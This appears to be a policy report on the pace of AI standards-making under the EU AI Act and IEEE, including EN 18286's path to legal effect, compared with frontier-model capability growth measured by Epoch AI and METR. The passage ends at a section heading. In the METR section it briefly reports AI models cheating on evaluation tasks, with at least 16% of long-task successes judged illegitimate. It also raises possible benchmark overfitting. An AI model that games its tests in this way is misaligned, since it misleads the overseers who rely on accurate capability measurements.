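| Project | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| P2976 | Explainable AI | NesCom backed a change to its PAR in October 2025 |
| P7021 | Ethical use of AI in climate work | Authorised in December 2025 |
| P3945.3 | Classifying industrial AI agents and assessing their maturity | Authorised in May or June 2026 |
| P4501 | Physical AI in manufacturing | Authorised in May or June 2026 |

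The change to P2976 appears in recommendations from IEEE SA (2025), and the two manufacturing projects appear in a list of approvals from IEEE SA (2026). Both manufacturing projects can run until 2030 without an extension. IEEE SA (2025) states that P7021 will not cover technical performance such as model accuracy, so new models are less likely to make it outdated.

P3426 comes closest to being a standard specifically for frontier models. It is also the most vulnerable to delay, because developers keep changing what there is to measure. The 2023 projects expire after four years, in 2027. If P3426 took as long as IEEE 7000, it would appear in March 2029.

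### IEEE standards and the law

An IEEE standard can't by itself give a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard. But IEEE encourages other standards bodies to adopt its texts under formal agreements. IEEE 7000 became an international standard this way, published as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) 14 months after IEEE's own edition.

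Outside the EU, a law can refer to an IEEE standard directly. But a regulator relying on IEEE 7003 would have to decide how to judge compliance, because the working group dropped certification from the project's aims.

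## How CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the EU AI Act

A company that wants the AI Act's presumption of conformity needs a harmonised standard, and only the European standards bodies can write one. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission requested the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. Only one of the 18, EN 18286, has since gained legal effect under the Act.

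JTC 21 has five working groups, which draft the standards. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't take part in the drafting. The national standards bodies then open an enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment on the draft. The working group addresses the comments, the national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. All 34 member countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, must then adopt it unchanged as a national standard, whereas ISO lets its members decide whether to adopt its standards.

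### Two missed deadlines

The Commission adopted its first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023. It gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, about 23 months, to write standards in ten areas. European standards take six years on average, so the two bodies would have had to work about three times as fast as usual, in all ten areas at once.

The final text of the AI Act appeared only in July 2024, so for more than half the time it was allowed, the committee was writing standards for requirements that the Parliament and the member states could still change.

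CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The Commission replied with a new request, M/613, which repealed the first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the same ten areas but changed the content to follow the final Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away. No draft had yet reached the enquiry stage, and CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

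Three weeks later, the committee's secretariat told national officials that the new deadline was August 2026, although the Commission's decision says 2025. The later date appeared in its slides, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). August 2026 was the date that mattered to companies, because the rules for high-risk systems were at the time due to apply then. The slides also correctly projected that the first standards would come in the second half of 2026.

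The Commission's request requires the standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. This does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage, so a standard can fully meet the request and still be some way behind the newest models.

### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286 supports the quality-management requirement in Article 17 of the Act. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Commission's standards page, and closed on 22 January 2026.

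The catalogue of iTeh Standards, an online seller, shows that the final vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From request to enquiry | 22 May 2023 to 30 October 2025 | 892 | 72% |
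| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 84 | 7% |
| Handling comments and final vote | 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 140 | 11% |
| From vote to adoption | 11 June to 12 July 2026 | 31 | 2% |
| From adoption to citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 94 | 8% |
| Total | 22 May 2023 to 14 October 2026 | 1,241 | 100% |

The total is just under 41 months, and almost three-quarters of it had passed before the public could comment. In that time, besides drafting, CEN and CENELEC had to accept the request and draw up a work programme, and the lawmakers had to finish the Act.

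The standard gained legal effect less than a year after the enquiry opened. The last steps ran slightly ahead of the catalogue's forecast, which had set publication for 4 August, even though the standard went through a full final vote. CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 that JTC 21 could skip that vote after a positive enquiry.

EN 18286 took about 38 months from the request to adoption, compared with just under 40 for ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but the European committee does not seem to have been slower than the international one. EN 18286 was late because its deadline required a pace that neither system had achieved for a management-system standard on AI.

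### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 seven months after the Commission's first request. European standards bodies prefer to use international standards where they can, and adopting this one for Article 17 would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work. But under the 2025 request, a harmonised standard can build on an international text only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives.

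According to the Commission's FAQ, ISO/IEC 42001 falls short of the AI Act's requirements on both goals and definitions. The two define risk differently, and their management systems serve different purposes. An organisation uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas a provider needs the system in Article 17 to ensure its products comply with the law. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 accordingly explains quality as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers.

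The draft has clauses on identifying the applicable legal requirements, setting a strategy for complying with them, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult people about a system's effects on their fundamental rights. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could use this annex to plan discussions with applicants' representatives or trade unions.

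JTC 21 took many of the draft's definitions from ISO's common text for management-system standards. Two annexes match the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard. A company that already follows either standard can use the annexes to see which parts of its system it can reuse and what it has to add.

Since ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026, Europe has had two management-system standards for AI. Only the other standard counts for Article 17 of the AI Act, even if a company has already paid for certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

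### What Annex ZA does

The Commission will not cite a standard without an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the law. This annex is generally called Annex Z, and in JTC 21's drafts it is Annex ZA. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, it takes up only about two pages.

The annex shows which clauses a company must follow to comply with a given article and which it need not. If the standard covers an article only partly, the annex must identify what is missing. It also lists any definitions that differ from those in the Act and states that the Act's definitions prevail. An auditor reading a clause on risk, for example, can't rely on a looser definition from another standard.

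The Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but the Commission did not request a separate standard on it. It told CEN and CENELEC to cover documentation in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. The draft of that standard, EN 18286, has a clause on product documentation, and a company would check the draft's Annex ZA to see whether following the clause satisfies the legal duty.

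The request also bars a standard from claiming to cover legal requirements that it addresses only by referring to another standard. The draft of EN 18286 avoids this problem because it doesn't require compliance with any other standard. The logging draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, relies on three: EN 18286, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft on risk management. Only EN 18286 was finished by July 2026, and companies won't be able to apply the logging standard in full until the other two are ready.

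### The other requested standards

At its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the planned dates for most of the drafts. Portail Qualité's list from July 2026 and the catalogues of standards sellers and national bodies show the drafts' progress since then. According to the European Parliament's research note, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development on 21 October 2026.

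| Subject | Draft | Plan in November 2025 | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Reached enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with logging | Separate draft, in development in July 2026 |
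| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with logging | Separate draft, in development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | No draft with this title on the July 2026 list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | New version before Christmas, comments resolved by the end of January 2026 | Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026 |
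| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development in July 2026 |

The logging draft reached its enquiry four months later than planned. The delay is much longer against an older schedule in iTeh's catalogue entry, which gives 12 February 2025 as the enquiry's due date. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), came out about five months after the target for finishing it. In late 2025, CEN and CENELEC still expected it to follow EN 18286 into enquiry soon, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

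The enquiry date for the cybersecurity draft is less certain. Slovenia issued its edition of the EN 18286 draft about two months after the enquiry on it opened (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*, 2026), and its edition of the logging draft about one month after. The date on the cybersecurity draft (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026) therefore suggests that it reached enquiry in May or early June 2026.

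The work on accuracy and robustness is the hardest to follow. In autumn 2025 these topics had their own draft, the second part of prEN 18229, with a newly approved scope. JTC 21 then split the first part into separate documents on logging, transparency and human oversight, and gave the second part's number to the transparency document. Portail Qualité lists only major projects, so the committee may be working on accuracy and robustness under another number not listed there.

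One narrower draft sets out how to evaluate computer-vision systems, which analyse images, and ISO and IEC are writing another for systems that process language. CYS, Cyprus's standards body, included a companion document that classifies computer-vision tasks in its list of public enquiries, with the date 6 July 2026. But no finished European standard specifies how accurate software should be when an employer buys it to rank job applicants.

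The request itself expires on 28 February 2027, but iTeh's catalogue forecasts publication of the logging standard for 30 May 2027. If that forecast holds, the Commission will probably have to extend the expiry date again, as it did in 2025 when it replaced the first request.

### Why the drafts are late

The Commission and the secretariat explain the delays differently. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives attributed them largely to a shortage of technical expertise. In slides from two months earlier, the secretariat stressed that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts are new to drafting standards. Each explanation suits the side that gave it, since the Commission set the deadlines and the secretariat has to meet them.

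Outsiders can't easily check either version because the committee's working documents are confidential. The newsletter, which a JTC 21 task group reviews, gives the most detailed public account of what happened to each draft.

#### Many members, few drafters

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting. Yet the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to small groups of already active experts. This suggests that the committee has enough people who want a say in the standards, but too few who can write them and have the time.

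JTC 21 has also been dividing its attention between the requested standards and work the Commission did not ask for, on guidelines for environmental impact, training organisations in AI ethics and the skills that AI ethicists need. The standard on ethicists' skills was published by July 2026, before eight of the nine requested subjects in the table had a recorded enquiry date. In September 2025 CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects outside the request until the requested drafts had been through their enquiries.

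The size of the group also makes the work harder, because each additional participant can object. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the work closely, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. In Smith's account, the disputes reflect a real conflict between being ready for August 2026 and getting the technical content right.

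#### More than 400 requests on one draft

By late 2025, the working group on the risk-management draft was dealing with more than 400 "reconsideration requests". At 15 minutes each, 400 requests would take 100 hours of meetings.

In November the group had finished the definitions and general requirements and was working on the clause that describes the risk-management process. A month later, two and a half years after the Commission's request, it was completing the review, along with the annexes, but was still clarifying the basic question of which organisations the standard applies to. To save time, the group had already set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026.

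Some of this is worthwhile, because risk management affects nearly every other requirement in the Act, and a careless definition would carry over into the logging standard and others that refer to it. But consensus rules give a committee no quick way to separate the important objections from the rest.

#### The Commission's assessments

The Commission checks whether each draft is fit to become a harmonised standard. At the Copenhagen meeting, it confirmed that it would check all the requested standards before their enquiries as well as at the end.

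This check delayed the cybersecurity standard. By November 2025 the working group had finished its discussions with the other groups and sent the draft to the Commission for a preview before the enquiry. The Commission found that the draft needed a series of improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began what the December newsletter calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". It aimed to finish before Christmas, but the draft probably didn't reach enquiry until about five months after Christmas.

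Early checks may save time overall. If the Commission found the same problems after publication, it would have to refuse or restrict the citation, and the committee would have to revise a finished standard and put it through another vote. The request gives this as a reason for involving public authorities at every stage. EN 18286 can't show whether early checks save time, because its enquiry had already opened when the Commission confirmed the policy.

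#### No international model to copy

European committees can often adopt an ISO or IEC text and add an annex, but this works only in part for the AI Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop two of the Act's key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

The main obstacle is that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The logging draft defines harm as injury or damage to health "or interference with fundamental rights", and notes that such interference may be intangible and that the person affected may not know about it. Engineers have much less experience estimating how often a hiring system will treat someone unfairly than how often a machine part will break, and existing product standards offer little help.

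Logging is a partial exception. ISO and IEC lead the work on ISO/IEC 24970, and the European draft builds on it, adding what the Act requires, such as special rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The international draft opened its ballot in November 2025, and the European draft reached its enquiry later.

These causes overlap, and there isn't enough evidence to tell exactly how much each contributed. The cybersecurity delay is the easiest to trace to a single decision. Shorter votes would have helped the other drafts only a little, judging by the timetable of EN 18286, most of which passed before the first vote began.

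### How long companies need after publication

After a standard is published, a company has to read it, compare it with its own procedures, change them and collect evidence that they work before it can comply. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) drew on 23 organisations to study the difficulties that AI providers face. Firms estimated that they need about a year to implement a technical standard.

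This is the firms' own estimate, and they have an interest in getting more time. Kilian teaches digital regulation and is on the board of the German AI Association, an industry body. Kilian also runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and employs Ebel. Still, a year is plausible for a management-system standard, since a company has to run its new procedures for a while before an auditor can judge them. Companies can prepare for several standards at the same time, but small ones may have only one or two people to do the work.

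The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies have almost 17 months between the adoption of EN 18286 and that date. They will have six months for the logging standard if it appears on 30 May 2027 as forecast.

To give companies a full year to prepare, the other standards needed to be published by 2 December 2026. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to adoption. At that speed, enquiries on the other standards needed to open by late March. The enquiry on the logging draft opened two months after that, and the one on the risk-management draft also opened too late.

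Companies can start from the enquiry drafts, but the text may change. JTC 21 also planned a technical report describing what the standards would contain and how they would fit together, so that companies could prepare in the meantime. It expected to send the report out for enquiry in early 2026, but in July the report was still in development.

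## How far frontier models move while a standard is being written

A company that waits three years for a standard may replace the model inside its product several times before the standard appears. How much that matters depends on how different the new models are. Release dates show how often a company faces a new model but not how much the models improve, since a developer can release several in a few months with little improvement between them. Capability has to be measured separately, and the best measurements are becoming less reliable as models improve.

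### Releases since May 2023

The table below lists the main releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (which develops Claude) since the Commission first requested AI standards. The dates up to December 2025 come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Some dates are for a particular version of a model. For example, Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, but Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.0 Flash to February 2025.

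The release dates for 2026 are less precise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its measurements of a model only once the model is public, so the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the latest possible date for several releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 28 September 2026, when Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model's planned successor.

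| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2023 | GPT-4 update, 13 June | Claude 2, 11 July; Claude 2.1, 21 November | |
| January to June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April; GPT-4o, 13 May | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 15 February; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24 May |
| July to December 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September; o1, 17 December | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update, 22 October | |
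| January to June 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February; o3, 16 April | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February; Claude Opus 4, 22 May | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 April |
| July to December 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August; GPT-5.1, 13 November; GPT-5.2, 11 December | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September; Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November; Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December |
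| January to December 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, by 20 February; GPT-5.4, by 10 April; GPT-5.5, by August; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, by 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Claude Opus 4.6, February; Claude Opus 4.7, by August; Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, by November | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 15 April; Gemini 4 Argon, by October |

At least 13 of these releases, or about one every 27 days, fell between 30 October 2025, when the enquiry on EN 18286 opened, and 14 October 2026, when the standard gained legal effect. Seven came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. The real number is probably higher, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon may also fall in this period. The count leaves out specialised variants such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which followed GPT-5.1 within a week.

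### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

GPT-4, the strongest model when the Commission made its request in May 2023, scores 125.8, with an error range of 114.6 to 132.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older and newer scores are comparable, the best score rose by about 40 points while EN 18286 went from request to legal effect. When the enquiry opened, the best available model was GPT-5 Pro, with 150.3, so almost 16 of those points came afterwards.

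Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. It dates the speedup to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

Individual releases are a poor guide to this growth. Of the five November and December 2025 releases in the table, only Gemini 3 Pro raised the best score. GPT-5.1 scored almost the same as GPT-5, and the error ranges of all five overlap.

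Models can also change without getting a new name. Epoch AI lists three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 with slightly different scores. It scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 four points below the March version, a gap well within the error range. A company whose applicant-ranking software runs on such a model may therefore need to retest the software even when the model's name is the same.

### METR's time horizon

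METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To get this figure, METR has professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. METR then gives the model the tools it needs, runs it six times on each task, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

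GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer buying hiring software would need to know which tasks fall into which group, and can't learn that from the time horizon.

METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles has fallen over time:

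- The original data, published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to a January 2026 update from METR (2026).
- METR's later fit for models released since 2023 gives about 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.
- The newest figure is about 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes it to The Information's report on METR's November update, which also put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week.

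Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is that the test suite METR was using in early 2026 had few long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

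Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which helps for now, but at the current rate models will soon outgrow those too. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the research institute Stanford HAI, describes the same problem with AI tests generally.

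ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

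A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the early part of METR's trend may exaggerate how much models improved.

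### Algorithms, computing power and the pace inside the labs

Developers can make a model stronger by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could train a model to the same level three years later with about 1/216 of the computing power.

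A capability that only a few companies can afford when a committee starts writing a standard may be affordable by the time the standard is published for many small companies, which have the least time to read standards.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

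The labs' own measurements differ on whether progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

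METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR cautioned that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's models were overfitted to the benchmarks or if the company's earlier growth had been unusually slow.

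Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The October report is hard to reconcile with a statement the following month by Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

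The disagreement over whether growth has accelerated matters less to a standards committee than it seems, because a steady rate can still be very fast. Even without acceleration, a committee that takes three years to write a standard has to deal with three years of growth at the current pace.

### The growth formula

If a measure doubles every *d* months, then in *T* months it doubles *T/d* times, and it grows by a factor of

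2^(T/d)

An ISO project has 36 months to reach its final vote. Over that period, a doubling time of seven months gives growth by a factor of 2^(36/7), or about 35. A doubling time of four months gives a factor of 2^9, or 512, and the newest figure, 3.6 months, gives 2^10, or 1,024.

The table applies the formula to the lags of ISO/IEC, IEEE and the European bodies, in months, taken from the histories of their standards. The last column uses the newest doubling time. Comparing it with the seven-month column shows how much the result depends on the doubling time chosen.

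| Interval | Months | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, adoption to legal effect | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| EN 18286, start of enquiry to legal effect | 11.5 | 3 times | 9 times |
| EN 18286, request to adoption | 38 | 43 times | 1,500 times |
| ISO/IEC 42001, drafting | 40 | 53 times | 2,200 times |
| EN 18286, request to legal effect | 41 | 58 times | 2,700 times |
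| ISO/IEC 22989, publication to European edition of the amendment, if on schedule | 56 | 256 times | 48,000 times |
| IEEE 7000, drafting | 63 | 512 times | 185,000 times |
| IEEE 7003, drafting | 95 | 12,000 times | 88 million times |

The last column shows what would happen if a committee took as long today and the current trend continued, not what happened while committees wrote the standards. ISO and IEC drafted ISO/IEC 42001 between 2020 and 2023, when the time horizon was doubling more slowly, so the factor of 53 is more accurate for that period.

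Over about a year, the formula works reasonably well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra was at about 40 hours by late September 2026. That is about 17 times as long in less than 14 months, while the formula gives about 13 times. The two time horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the match is only rough.

The extrapolation is much weaker over three years. METR's earlier estimate of a 129-day doubling time gives about 360-fold growth over 36 months, and the confidence interval around that estimate gives anything from about 120-fold to 1,500-fold. After 1,024-fold growth, a model that handles a work week today would handle tasks that take one person about 20 years. Nobody could time people on such tasks, so the measurement would have become meaningless long before then.

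Even one-year forecasts have been off. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours at least three months before the year ended. A committee that predicts in its first month what models will be able to do at publication has to forecast three years ahead.

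### What the numbers leave out

A clause in a standard becomes outdated when something it assumes is no longer true, for example that a person reads every result before anyone acts on it. A higher benchmark score does not by itself make such an assumption false, because that also depends on how companies use the model. By contrast, EN 18286 requires providers to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and the reason for that duty is the same whether the model's time horizon is two hours or forty.

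METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers a program can check. The November update included tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at designing evaluations, from what METR calls "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

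Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this argument furthest. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies to compare the length of tasks that models complete there 80% of the time with the length the METR trend would predict. The predicted length for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. According to Naam, OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than predicted between June and October.

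The gap is too large to ignore, but its exact size is uncertain. Naam had to estimate the predicted time horizon from scores on Epoch AI's index, because METR had not measured the newest models with its older tasks. Employees may also give a model the work they find hardest, including some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, the real tasks are closer than METR's to what a standard governs. If models improve more slowly on such work, the factors in the table overstate how far a product will change while a committee drafts a standard.

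The opposite can happen when companies start using models for a new kind of task. Suppose the applicant-ranking software at first only scores each applicant, and a recruiter decides what to do with the score. Then the supplier turns it into an agent that writes to applicants, arranges interviews and rejects people. Its ranking accuracy may not have changed, but now a mistake reaches the applicant before anyone in the company sees it, and a record of scores is no longer enough to show what went wrong.

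Changes like this are much less frequent than releases, and benchmark scores don't show when they happen. They may matter more to a committee than any of the factors in the table, because they alter what a system does and who can stop it. The time horizon is relevant here mainly as a warning, because a company is more likely to let a model act alone on a task that takes a person a day if the model usually completes such tasks.

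### Which pace should a committee follow?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

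Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly says that, outside the labs, companies must reorganise their work, governments must build expertise, and workers must decide when to trust the systems. The evidence on standards fits this, since the firms that Kilian and colleagues studied estimated that implementing just one standard takes them about a year.

If this view is right, committees are in a better position than the table suggests. They should compare their drafting time with the years a hospital or an employer needs to change how it works, and by that measure a three-year process looks slow but not hopeless. Committees would also learn more from watching how organisations use AI than from following each release, and they could start with the sectors that are adopting AI fastest.

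The argument is weaker where a new model reaches users without any organisational change. If a supplier replaces the model behind its hiring software, every customer has the new version the same day. People who misuse AI don't need to wait for an organisation to adapt either. In these cases the pace of releases matters directly, and a rule that depends on how the old model behaved may suddenly stop working.

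Slow adoption also does not excuse slow revision. Axios quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, as saying that nobody designed today's political, economic and legal institutions to take in AI this quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform because of the same mismatch. For standards bodies, that would mean using the time that slow adoption gives them to find out where organisations let models act on their own, before those practices become too common to change.

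## Ways to write standards faster and what they cost

Standards bodies can save time by dropping a vote, letting fewer people draft, publishing a lighter type of document or starting from someone else's text. Each of these takes away someone's chance to object. In October 2025, after missing the Commission's second deadline for the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to try a smaller drafting group and fewer votes.

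### The October 2025 package

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025. They wanted the main AI standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to the working groups "for information and final comments", followed by the usual public enquiry.

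If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote, in which national bodies accept or reject the final text. JTC 21 would leave the enquiry comments for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

The package can skip the final vote because it defers the comments. If a committee changes a draft after the enquiry, national bodies need to vote again to approve the changes, but if nothing changes, they would be voting on the same text twice. ISO also drops its final vote when the draft doesn't change, but only after the committee has considered the comments. Under the package, JTC 21 would publish first and consider them later.

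Suppose a consumer group notices during the enquiry that a draft on bias doesn't require providers to test how hiring software treats older applicants. Under the package, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with this gap. Unless the Commission noticed the gap in its own check, the standard would give a presumption of conformity until JTC 21 finished a new version and the Commission cited it.

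### What happened to the drafts

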